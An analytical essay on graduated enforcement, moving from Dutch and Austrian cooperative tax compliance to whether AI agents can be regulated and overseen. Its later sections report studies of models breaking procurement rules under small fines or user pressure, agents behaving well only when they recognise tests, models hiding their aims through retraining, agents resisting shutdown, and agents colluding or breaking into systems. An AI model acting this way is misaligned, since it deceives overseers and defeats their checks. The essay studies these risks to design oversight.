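The Dutch government announced a pilot of horizontal monitoring with 20 very large companies in April 2005. *Cooperative Tax Compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014) cites horizontal monitoring as an example of practice changing in line with the slippery-slope framework. But the framework can't have inspired the pilot, because it was published three years later. Officials involved from the start told Stevens and colleagues that they had worked largely by intuition.

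In 2007 the government surveyed only the participating companies' tax directors and the officials who dealt with them, and called the results clearly favourable. At the end of 2009 the tax administration opened the programme to all medium-sized companies without a separate evaluation. The programme reached small firms through their accountants and tax advisers, and 33,462 had joined by the end of 2011. Larger companies signed up more slowly. By March 2012, 177 of 1,370 very large companies and 954 of 10,101 medium-sized ones had individual agreements.

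A committee chaired by Leo Stevens, a tax professor, reviewed the programme in 2012. One of its five members also worked for the tax administration, and finance ministry staff assisted it. Despite these ties, its *Summary of the ‘Tax supervision’ report* criticised the speed of the expansion, although it endorsed the idea. The administration had started without a business case, a baseline measurement or explicit performance indicators. It couldn't show that costs had fallen for itself or for taxpayers, and the effect on tax revenue was uncertain.

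The committee thought the programme suited very large companies best, because accounting and corporate governance rules already required them to have strong internal controls. Medium-sized companies had fewer such controls, and raising these to the same standard might cost more than membership was worth. Small firms' accountants would have to do extra checks and would charge for them. The tax office might then save money only by moving the cost of supervision onto taxpayers.

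The administration later redesigned the programme for large companies. It now draws up an individual supervision plan for each of the hundred or so largest and most complex organisations instead of signing a standard agreement with them. Agreements with other large companies run for a fixed term, so a company has to show again that it qualifies. The fixed term is sensible because a new tax director or owner can make an old assessment unreliable.

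A more recent Dutch evaluation covered supervision of all taxpayers, including large companies. In an internal memo of January 2025, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst, 2025) reported that officials were auditing fewer companies' books and checking fewer returns by hand, and that the evaluators had so far seen no effect on compliance. However, *Evaluatie toezicht belastingdienst*, a summary of the evaluation by the research firm Panteia, warns that fewer checks after filing carry risks and recommends empirical research on how the decline affects compliance. The lack of an observed effect is therefore weak evidence that the checks weren't needed.

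### Austria's before-and-after figures

Austria piloted the Dutch idea from 2011 to 2016. Seventeen company groups took part, and Elmecker and colleagues had enough data to evaluate 12 of them, including Red Bull and Shell Austria. They compared the tax years before and after each group joined.

| Measure | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' working days per tax year | 41.6 | 40.5 |
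| Days from tax return to final assessment | 230 | 28 |
| Appeals per assessment | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Later changes per assessment | 0.217 | 0.038 |

The fall in working days is too small to mean much. Officials spent less time per year on six of the groups and more on the other six. The evaluators also had to estimate how much time team leaders had spent before the pilot, because nobody had recorded it. But the 12 groups had grown from 135 taxable units at their last ordinary audit to 200 during the pilot, and some of the officials' time went into one-off work such as entry audits. The programme may save more time once that work is finished, but the pilot was too short to tell.

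The gain in speed is much larger. It is somewhat overstated because Elmecker and colleagues could count only final assessments, which left out 54 of the 423 issued after companies joined, and because technical problems had delayed some of the earlier assessments. But the 54 omitted assessments would have to take about 1,600 days each to bring the average back up to 230 days.

Much of the remaining improvement follows from the pilot's design. Ordinary audits reopened assessments years later, and companies then appealed. The pilot replaced most of those audits with regular meetings, so there were fewer occasions to reopen assessments. Companies did get certainty sooner, which was one of the programme's aims. But an assessment that nobody reopens may still be wrong, so the figures don't show that companies paid the right tax.

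The certainty seldom came from formal advance rulings. Over 27 company tax years, the 12 groups made only five requests for an opinion that they could rely on legally. They presumably settled most questions in the meetings.

The evaluation team recommended making the programme permanent if the government clarified the law and the entry criteria and trained its staff. Taxand's *Horizontal Monitoring Made in Austria*, a tax adviser's account, says the positive evaluation led to a law that took effect in January 2019. Companies have to apply and meet set conditions, as CEE Legal Matters' *Introducing Horizontal Monitoring in Austria* explains. One is an expert's report on the company's tax control system. The Dutch administration, by contrast, had declined to set minimum requirements for these systems or to certify them. An outside report makes entry more predictable, but the company pays the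 expert who writes it.

### Rating companies without an agreement

Britain and Australia rate large companies whether or not the companies want to cooperate. The British tax authority assigns a named official to each of the largest businesses and rates the business as low, moderate, moderate-high or high risk. It normally reviews low-risk companies every three years and the others every year. The Australian Taxation Office, which had earlier built its Compliance Model around taxpayers' attitudes, looks for what it calls "justified trust". Its reviewers examine a large company's tax controls, its unusual transactions and the reasons its taxable profit differs from the profit in its accounts. They then state how confident they are that the company has paid the right tax.

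A rating system covers the companies that would never volunteer, which are probably the ones an authority most needs to watch. It also makes it routine to move companies up and down the pyramid, since a company that hides a scheme gets a worse rating and more scrutiny. But a company that has promised nothing may disclose less. An authority can combine ratings with voluntary agreements, as the redesigned Dutch programme partly does by planning supervision individually for its largest companies.

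### Why the revenue effect is hard to find

Companies choose whether to join a cooperative programme, and officials choose whom to accept. Suppose careful companies underpay their tax by 1 percent and careless ones by 6 percent. If 80 percent of members and 40 percent of other companies are careful, members will underpay by 2 percent on average and the others by 4 percent. The programme will seem to halve underpayment even if it changes nobody's behaviour. The Dutch administration later commissioned research comparing large organisations with and without agreements, and any such comparison has this problem.

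Comparing the same companies before and after they join avoids some of this problem but creates another. Auditors usually measure underpayment by what they find, and they check companies less after they join. The 12 Austrian groups had to pay an extra €81.4 million after their last two ordinary audits. Elmecker and colleagues regard this as tax paid late, which the programme could bring in on time. That may be true, but the extra bills could stop either because the companies pay the right amount from the start or because auditors no longer find the shortfall.

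An authority could get a better estimate of the programme's effect by choosing at random which qualified applicants join this year and which wait two years. It would audit a sample from both groups equally thoroughly and compare the share of tax owed that each had not paid. Total revenue would be a poor measure because one large company's bad year could obscure the effect. Members might object to full audits after being promised light ones, so the authority should include this possibility in the agreement from the start.

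The programme can also affect companies outside it. Its supporters expect officials to use the time they save to audit riskier taxpayers. Dutch staff feared that budget cuts would take that time away, and the Stevens committee warned that fraud could then increase overall. An evaluator should therefore check whether officials spent the saved time on those audits.

### Objections and safeguards

Critics complain that big companies get better treatment. The Dutch government has repeatedly answered that members pay tax under the same law as everyone else, and its officials may depart from the standard agreement only in exceptional cases. But access to officials is valuable in itself. *De relatie met de Belastingdienst 2024 onderzoeksrapportage* (2025), a survey by the Dutch association of tax advisers (NOB), found that advisers who worked under an agreement or served very large companies mostly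 had a fixed contact at the tax office. Most others had only a helpline or a central email address. A tax office could reduce this inequality by answering advance questions from non-members within a published deadline.

An official who meets the same tax director every month may also become reluctant to doubt her. The Dutch guide for officials calls this the "risk of attachment". Participants in the Austrian workshops worried that routine could blind officials to problems, but officials and companies also saw staff changes as a risk. The office could keep the same official and have a second one, who never meets the company, review the largest decisions.

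Confidential deals are harder for outsiders to check. When Elmecker and colleagues asked tax officials and companies what they associated with the programme, some answered "deals". Such fears of corruption made up only 53 of 4,861 answers and were suspicions rather than reports of misconduct. Austrian law forbids officials to bargain over the amount of tax. Dutch officials have some discretion, within the law, when they settle old disputes before signing an agreement. The Dutch government has published the model agreement, but tax secrecy covers the settlements and the removal of companies from the programme. A national audit office could examine a random sample of settlements and publish the number of removals without naming anyone.

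The minister's 2010 answer also implies that a company could disclose an aggressive but arguable scheme and remain in the programme. He expected members not to keep testing the limits of the law, but said that an agreement survives if the company is fully open in advance. Disclosure lets the tax office learn about the scheme early and challenge it or ask parliament to change the law. The tax office shouldn't reduce its audits of a company that keeps proposing such schemes, because disclosing some of them doesn't prove that the company has disclosed them all.

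### PwC Australia

Information can also leak from government to taxpayers. From 2013 the Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting firm PwC, about new rules against tax avoidance by multinationals. He signed confidentiality agreements, then shared what he learned with colleagues, who used it to sell multinational clients ways around a law due to start in January 2016.

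The tax office noticed suspicious restructuring soon after the law took effect, but said that secrecy rules limited what it could tell the Treasury. In late 2022 the board that regulates tax advisers barred Collins from practising as a tax agent for two years and ordered PwC to improve its training on conflicts of interest. After the Senate published internal emails in May 2023, PwC's chief executive stepped down and the firm sold its government consulting business for one dollar.

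PwC was advising on a new law, so the case isn't evidence about how members of cooperative compliance programmes behave. But advisers also attend programme meetings, and they have other clients. An adviser who hears that the tax office will accept a certain price for the machinery maker's patents has learned something she can sell to the maker's competitors. The office can remove much of this advantage by publishing its general positions. When information has to stay secret, the office should record who received it and make the adviser personally liable for misusing it.

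In 2024 Australia changed its law to let the tax office share more information about advisers' misconduct. It also raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax exploitation schemes from A$7.8 million to A$780 million. The old maximum was small for a firm of PwC's size. Even the new one will deter advisers only if officials who discover a breach of trust can tell the people who were betrayed.

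## Can an AI system be the regulated party?

The regulated parties so far have all been people, or organisations that people run. Suppose an AI agent buys a company's office supplies and orders toner from a supplier the law doesn't allow. A regulator can warn or fine the company. Warning or fining the agent as well would achieve something only if the agent has the features that make warnings and fines work on firms.

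The answer also depends on what the regulator means by "the agent". A model is the set of numbers that training produces, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. A conversation instance is one copy handling one conversation, and it keeps nothing when the conversation ends. A deployed agent with memory is a model that an operator, such as the toner buyer's employer, has given standing instructions, tools, stored notes and perhaps a budget.

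### Six tests

The enforcement pyramid and the game theory behind it take several things about firms for granted. A regulator can turn them into questions about an AI system:

1. Will the same party still exist at the next encounter?
2. Does its conduct depend on how the regulator treated it last time?
3. Does it have a stake in future encounters?
4. Does it have something a sanction can take away?
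5. Is it open to reasons?
6. Does it control its own conduct?

The table gives the answers one would expect from how these systems work. Experiments could overturn some of them.

| Test | Conversation instance | Model | Deployed agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Ends with the conversation | Lasts until the developer retrains or withdraws it | Lasts as long as the operator keeps its memory and model |
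| Conduct that depends on past treatment | Only within the conversation | Only if the developer retrains it | Yes, if its notes record the treatment and it uses them |
| Stake in future encounters | None | None that is obvious | Possible, if its task continues |
| Something to take away | The rest of the conversation | Its deployment, but the developer bears the loss | Its budget, tools and permissions |
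| Openness to reasons | Possible, until the conversation ends | Only through its instances | Possible, and it can store the correction |
| Control over its own conduct | Limited by instructions it didn't choose | Only through its instances | Limited by what its operator tells it |

The deployed agent is the most plausible candidate for the regulated party, but it depends heavily on its operator. An operator can wipe the agent's notes the day after a warning, or replace the underlying model while keeping the agent's name, and either change takes seconds.

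An evaluator could test whether past treatment matters by starting two identical copies of the toner agent, letting both break the rule, and warning only one. A week later, she would give both similar orders to place without repeating the warning, since repeating it would show only that the agent follows its instructions. If the warned copy complies more often, the warning had a lasting effect.

Openness to reasons needs a more careful test, because an agent that changes its answer whenever someone objects isn't open to reasons. The evaluator could give some copies a good argument for the certified supplier and others a bad argument, equally long and confident, for the uncertified one. Persuasion in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense requires the good argument to sway many more copies than the bad one.

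An AI system that fails these tests may still obey the law reliably, because a developer can train it to. But a regulator can't expect warnings, threats and forgiveness to make it obey.

### Twelve models buy toner

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models on a toner order. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and was told to look for good value on a tight budget. Three suppliers had no environmental certificate and charged $2,800 to $3,100. Two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, and were slower and of lower quality. The instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation, and a model complied if it recommended a certified supplier.

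The researchers worded the regulation as a command, as a neutral statement that it covered such purchases, or as something optional. They also varied the information the model received about enforcement, from nothing to a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. They ran each combination 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate.

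The most interesting result came from adding a small fine of $2,400 to the command and describing an audit as "unlikely but possible." The table shows how often six of the models complied, as a percentage of runs.

| Model | Command alone | Command with the small fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 |
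| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 |

Five of the twelve models stayed at 100 percent compliance. The other seven complied less often, but some of the declines were tiny. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 100 to 96 percent, a difference of about one run in 25, and Okamoto and colleagues put the margin of error for a single figure at roughly 10 points either way. The declines for Gemini and Gemma are far too large to be due to chance.

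These two models seem to have treated the fine as a price. If an "unlikely" audit has a one-in-five chance of happening, as the researchers assumed, the expected fine is $480. The cheapest certified supplier costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so a company that breaks the rule saves $1,920 on average. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, the expected fine was $5,760, and Gemini complied every time.

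Arithmetic alone can't explain the decline. A purely calculating buyer who had heard of no fine would disobey and save the full $2,400, yet Gemini always complied when given only the command. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a charge for extra care. Stating the figures may likewise have turned an obligation into something the company could pay to avoid.

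Another possible explanation is that a model given a command with no stated penalty responds as if the penalty were severe. Naming a $2,400 fine would then limit how severe the penalty could be. Researchers could test this by giving the command and adding that no penalty exists. If Gemini still always complied, the command itself, rather than an assumed penalty, would explain its compliance.

Stating a fine smaller than the gain from a violation can be worse than stating no fine, which is a problem for a pyramid with small penalties at its lower levels. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that operators of models that respond this way leave the amounts out of the instructions. But a regulator publishes its penalties so that firms can see what refusing to comply leads to, and an agent that can search the web may find them.

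News of enforcement against others raised compliance much more. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok complied in 8 percent of runs and Gemini in 12 percent. When the instructions added that the regulator had fined another company, they complied in 92 and 80 percent. The news had little effect on GLM, the least compliant model. Bowles thought most firms watch what happens to cheats, and some models respond to such news at least as strongly.

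### Who is in control?

Other versions of the experiment are relevant to whether an agent controls its own conduct. When the instructions included a manager's permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. The effect was even stronger when the employee had an urgent deadline, and no model then complied in more than 9 percent of runs with the neutral wording and the small fine. The researchers then told the models to follow the law whatever a user asked, and only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100 percent compliance.

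In these cases the employee or manager largely determined what the agent did, so sanctioning the agent would miss the person whose pressure caused the violation. It would be a bit like fining the nursing home's aides for restraints the director ordered.

In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the model's response mentioned the regulation while recommending a supplier that broke it, so ignorance of the rule was rarely the problem. A human buyer who did this would look like one of Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculators, but the savings here went to the company, not the buyer.

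Models were also easy to correct. When an employee asked the assistant to double-check a non-compliant recommendation, it often switched to a certified supplier. This is convenient for a regulator who wants to start at the base of the pyramid. But the employee gave no reason to switch, so the result is evidence that a second look helps, not that the model weighs arguments.

### What one order can't show

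The fine in this experiment was only described in the instructions, and the company in the scenario would have paid it. The results therefore show how models weigh the law and their operator's costs, but not whether a model has a stake of its own.

Each run started afresh, so no model broke the rule, suffered a penalty and then chose again. Okamoto and colleagues leave the effect of remembering past enforcement to future work. To study learning from sanctions, a researcher could give an agent a budget and a series of orders, and deduct a fine after a violation. A second copy should break the same rule without a fine. A third should lose the same amount to a price rise, since an agent might change suppliers simply because it has less to spend.

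The scenario also covers only one rule and one kind of purchase. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, which means companies can run them on their own computers, and the strongest current models may respond differently.

### Punishment in a repeated game

Economists use a standard game to study whether punishment sustains cooperation. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gains 0.6. In one version, players see what the others gave and can then spend one token to remove three from another player. In experiments with people, this option raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens.

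In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. One mid-sized model contributed 15.56 tokens without the option and 13.59 with it.

The models may still have responded to punishment. At three of the six model sizes, players who gave more received more punishment, which gave them good reason to give less. But the model whose contributions fell most showed no such pattern. The largest model mostly punished players who gave little, as a regulator would want, but its contributions didn't rise either.

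It is also unclear how much the models were told about their punishments. The sample prompts for later rounds list what each player gave and what the model earned, with no separate entry for punishment. If the version with punishment used the same format, the only sign of punishment in the prompt was lower earnings than expected. A firm might not change its conduct either if money went missing from its account without explanation.

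The study tests more directly whether a stake in future encounters matters. Teo told some models that the game would last ten rounds, and others that it had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, as Scholz's theory predicts, while smaller models gave about the same in both. Yet when Teo announced the final round, the largest model almost always kept giving its usual amount, although it no longer had a stake in future rounds. Teo concludes that the model responds to the type of game and doesn't work out what its position in the game implies.

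A party that cooperates in the last round is easy to regulate, but it isn't cooperating because of what the regulator might do next. Teo cites another researcher's benchmark in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round. If that holds up, more capable systems will fit the pyramid's assumptions better, and regulators will have more need of the pyramid. Teo's paper is a working draft on one family of models, so it is stronger evidence that results from humans may not carry over to AI than that punishment never works on AI.

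### What could a fine take from an agent?

Legal scholars disagree about whether sanctions could work on AI agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would deter them. A developer might be able to build in such values, but this could backfire. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued that a program that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, so making the penalties in the middle of the pyramid effective in this way would weaken shutdown, the sanction at the top.

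Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not because of their motives. A customer service agent that misstates a refund policy in an unfamiliar case isn't pursuing its own interests, and it won't learn the policy from a penalty. For violations caused by incompetence, Kagan and Scholz recommend that the regulator act as a consultant.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think the law will have to act on AI agents directly, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews and pursue goals that differ from their users'. On their account, an agent needs money even if it doesn't like money, because almost any goal takes resources, above all computing power. A competent agent will therefore refrain from a violation if the sanction sets back its goal by more than the violation advances it. They say this argument doesn't require agents to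 be conscious.

The argument is strongest for agents with long-running, open-ended goals. A fine could obstruct the later goals of an agent that runs an online shop for years, whereas an agent that places one toner order and stops has no later goals to obstruct. People probably also have more reason to worry about the agent that runs the shop.

Arbel and colleagues see identity as the main obstacle to making an AI system the regulated party. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. If a court penalises the wrong agent, the one that caused the harm has no reason to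 change.

The law would therefore need two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each action to a responsible human. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. To provide both, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate, so a court could trace them to the A-corp and its owners.

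Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. The AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because the A-corp could lose its money and computing power if they trusted the wrong one. A-corps that chose badly would go broke, and the survivors would behave like single agents with assets to lose.

If this worked, an A-corp would have an identity, a stake in the future and assets to forfeit. But that depends on a prediction about competition, and a badly organised A-corp could do a lot of harm before it ran out of money. The proposal also faces the deterrence trap, because an owner could put $1,000 of computing credit into an A-corp and let it take a risk that might cost strangers $1 million. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, and a law could also require A-corps to carry insurance.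 Oliver's worry remains, because an A-corp that guards its resources for its own goals has interests that may conflict with its owner's.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI agents as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company. Software would check the terms attached to an agent each time the agent acted. Like a car's number plate, registration would provide thin identity without treating the agent as a party. This seems the better fit for an agent with no stake of its own.

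### Sanctions or an inner sense of duty

A later article, *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), lists sanctions that the law might apply to an agent: disabling it, removing it from a register, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it or destroying it. A regulator could arrange these into a pyramid fairly easily. Kolt doubts that it would work well, for three reasons. Developers and users may not want to build agents that the law can stop, because they would lose income. People may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. And these sanctions may not deter an agent whose motives differ from those of humans and companies.

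Only the last of these doubts concerns deterrence. Disabling an agent works by incapacitation rather than deterrence, so some of the sanctions at the top of the pyramid could still work even if agents turn out to be indifferent to threats, provided that someone can switch them off.

Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system take an "internal point of view" towards the law, using its rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. An agent with this attitude, the opposite of Holmes's bad man, would comply even when nobody was watching, and it might respect a rule's purpose instead of searching for loopholes.

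Kolt acknowledges that it is difficult to tell such an agent from one that merely behaves well when someone measures it. GPT-OSS looks promising in the toner experiment because the small fine did not change its response to a command. But under the neutral wording, a deadline reduced its compliance to 9 percent. An agent that accepted the rule as a standard would presumably not stop following it because a colleague was in a hurry.

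### Retraining

When a model misbehaves, its developer can retrain it with a penalty for each bad answer, so that it gives fewer of them. This resembles a sanction. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) explicitly borrow from the economics of crime in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. In their experiment, one model writes code and another decides whether to flag the code as wrong.

Let *q* be the chance of an audit, *G* the gain from a bad answer, and *D* the difference between the reward for a good answer and the reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. In the basic model, training favours good answers when *qD* is greater than *G*. If *G* is 1 and *D* is 5, the auditor has to check more than a fifth of the answers for training to favour good ones. The taxpayer in Allingham and Sandmo's model faces much the same calculation.

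The auditor's incentives also cause problems. An auditor rewarded for catching errors gains little from checking once the first model improves, so the first model can again benefit from giving bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that fixed rewards don't generally keep answers good and audits rare, so their system keeps adjusting the rewards. With a fairly small model, it cut hallucinated answers on programming problems by up to 52 percent.

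Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" narrowly, to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, without implying that the model reasons about rewards. The penalty is a change to the model's numerical parameters.

A fine changes what a factory manager expects to pay for breaking a rule, but not her aims. If the fines stop, she may remove the safety guard from a press again. Retraining an AI model can change whatever in it corresponds to those aims, and the change may last after the penalties end. This is more like replacing the manager than fining her, so it can work on a model that has no memory of past enforcement, no stake in the future and no assets.

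To tell whether an AI system has been influenced or altered, a regulator can keep the model's weights fixed and see whether its conduct changes in response to a stored warning, an announced penalty or a good argument. If it does, persuasion or deterrence has worked. If the conduct changes only when the weights do, the developer has altered the system.

The threat of retraining could in principle deter a model that had aims and would lose them. But the model might behave well during training and inspections to keep those aims, then return to its old conduct. A calculating firm does the same when it puts a machine guard back on for the inspector's visit, except that the model's good behaviour would hide the aims the developer was trying to remove. Building a model to dislike retraining therefore has the same flaw as building one to value its freedom.

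Retraining is also a blunt response to a single violation. If one company's toner agent breaks a rule, retraining the model changes every copy, including those that had been complying, and may introduce new faults in tasks that nobody is checking. If the auditor misses a certain kind of error, retraining may also reinforce it, much as American nursing homes produced excellent paperwork when inspectors checked paperwork. Fewer detected violations are therefore not enough to show that the retraining worked.

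Retraining also weakens the record that the pyramid relies on. A regulator goes easier on a party that has cooperated for years, but that record may come from an earlier version of the model. The California official who treated every nursing home visit as a potential prosecution had a similar worry about staff changes. Old violations are also weaker evidence, since retraining may have removed their cause. The regulator should test the new version before relying on past cooperation or violations.

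A model can't carry out an order to retrain itself by a given date, so the order has to go to the developer. The developer has money to lose, expects to deal with the regulator again and controls how the model is trained.

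## Designing graduated oversight of AI systems and their developers

Only the developer can retrain a model, but the company that uses the toner agent still has to decide how much the agent may do without asking. The company can widen or narrow those permissions according to the agent's track record. Overseeing the developer is a separate design problem. A regulator can respond to the developer's conduct, much as an inspector responds to a nursing home's.

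### Earned autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend requiring human approval for an agent's actions at first and relaxing the requirement as the agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They also want companies that deploy agents to set the conditions for expanding or restricting that autonomy. In one of their examples, a scheme from Amazon's cloud business, agents begin under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security event.

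An employee might have to approve each of the toner agent's orders for the first two months. If the agent breaks no rules in that time, it may then place orders below $500 by itself, and the employee checks one in ten of them afterwards. If it buys from a prohibited supplier, the employee goes back to approving every order.

This is the opposite of how the enforcement pyramid starts. An inspector who fines a conscientious director on the first visit may lose the director's cooperation, but making a new agent wait for approval delays its operator and, as far as anyone knows, does little other harm. So there is much less reason to be lenient with a new agent than with a new firm, and Harrington's two inspection groups were only a weak reason for leniency even with firms.

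A clean record is weak evidence of an agent's reliability unless it is long. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of its orders has about a 5 percent chance of placing 300 orders without a violation, so 300 clean orders are decent evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. A company would need about 30,000 clean orders to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The shorter record may be enough for an agent that orders toner, but not for one that could delete a hospital's files.

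The record also depends on the people who check the agent's work. Bengio and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. If an employee has approved 300 requests this way, the agent's spotless record is no evidence that it behaved well. The company could test the employee by occasionally giving her a bad order to see whether she rejects it, much as the drug company manager slipped weak samples into his laboratory's work.

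### Containing an agent that doesn't learn

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge, as Wikipedia's editors do. An agent that breaks the rules gets a warning, then a limit on how often it can contribute, then a suspension of some privileges, and finally a ban. Serious violations, such as colluding with other agents, count more than bad content.

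Because many agents remember nothing between tasks, Johnson expects these sanctions to deter only agents that keep memories and operators who pay attention. For the rest, the sanctions work as containment, limiting the harm an agent can do whether or not its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 entries a day and 2 percent of them are false. Limiting it to 50 entries a day cuts the false ones from 20 to one, even though the agent is no more accurate.

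Restricting an AI agent is usually easier to undo and much cheaper than closing a nursing home, so an operator can do it at the first violation instead of reserving incapacitation for the top of the pyramid. This is probably the most useful change to the pyramid for AI agents, because it doesn't depend on whether they respond to fines.

Johnson also separates broken agents from hostile ones. If an agent's errors look random, the system quarantines it, which reduces its influence without counting as a step towards a ban. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. This resembles Kagan and Scholz's advice on incompetent organizations, with a deadline added. Johnson treats systematic errors as a sign of hostility, but a faulty model can also make the same mistake every time. An operator should probably look for other evidence of intent before treating systematic errors as an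 attack.

None of this has much evidence yet. Johnson simulated 100 agents, and the full set of rules selected entries more accurately than a simple majority vote, but the simulation never used the sanctions.

### Why a good record can mislead

An agent may behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. For one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the more aware of this they were, the fewer covert actions they took. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement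 came from recognising tests. Those models are now old, but in July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed awareness of evaluation among the tendencies that make oversight harder.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every 20 ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 200 tests, it fails to recognise 20, so it has a 36 percent chance of committing no violations. An agent that broke the rule just as often but recognised no tests would commit about ten.

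Managers at the Westray and Pike River mines had a similar advantage when they knew of every visit in advance. A company can reduce the problem by basing the agent's record on ordinary work and choosing at random, after the agent has finished, which tasks to check. Checking afterward is reasonable for toner orders, which the company can cancel, but not for actions that could do serious harm before anyone checks them.

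Even an honest sample of an agent's ordinary work covers only what it has had the chance to do. An agent with hidden aims could behave well on small orders until the company trusted it with large ones. Earned autonomy therefore works much better for agents that make honest mistakes than for agents that deceive the people checking them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their report doesn't address agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as their developers built them.

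Records from many copies of a model provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the copies can share a fault. If 1,000 copies of a toner-ordering agent have each placed 300 orders without a violation, they may all still have a fault that appears only when a supplier's certificate expires, and all 1,000 could then commit the same violation on the same day. Copies can also act together. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 700 OpenAI agents joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When one copy commits a violation, an operator should restrict every copy until someone finds the cause. After a good record, the operator should loosen restrictions only for the kind of task that record covers.

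When a developer releases a new version of an AI system, it may be unclear whether the old version's record still applies. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer could change a sanctioned "Model A" by 1 percent and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean reputation. Starting every new agent under tight restrictions removes most of the benefit of doing this, because a new identity is then worth less than a good record.

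A model update may also make an agent's deserved good record out of date. Bengio and colleagues want developers to announce material changes to a model, and operators then to renew the agent's credentials. In Johnson's system, an agent's reputation is *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* counts good outcomes, *β* counts bad ones, and both start at 1. After 98 good outcomes and no bad ones, the score is 0.99, and one bad outcome lowers it only to 0.98. But Johnson shrinks both counts while an agent is inactive. Once they have shrunk to a tenth of their size, the score is still 0.99, but one bad outcome lowers it to 0.90. An operator could likewise shrink the counts as soon as the developer changes the model, rather than discard the whole record.

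Some actions should need human approval however good an AI agent's record is. Singapore's framework for AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, lists high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user chooses to reserve for approval. Requiring approval for these regardless of record is like starting above the lowest level of an enforcement pyramid.

### The developer as the regulated party

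A company that uses an AI agent may not know enough to prevent the agent's violations. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses and customers know how they will use the models, but neither group has both kinds of knowledge. They would keep the customer primarily responsible and also regulate the developer and any firm in between. They think supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously. If so, a regulator should respond to how a developer tests, contains and monitors its models, rather than wait for one to cause harm.

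Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, arranges the tools of AI governance from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial. The better-known ranking in the European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that nobody can calculate the probability of some harms from AI, and suggests that regulators pay more attention to responsiveness and use several instruments.

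For general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, the Act gives the European Commission something close to an enforcement pyramid. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

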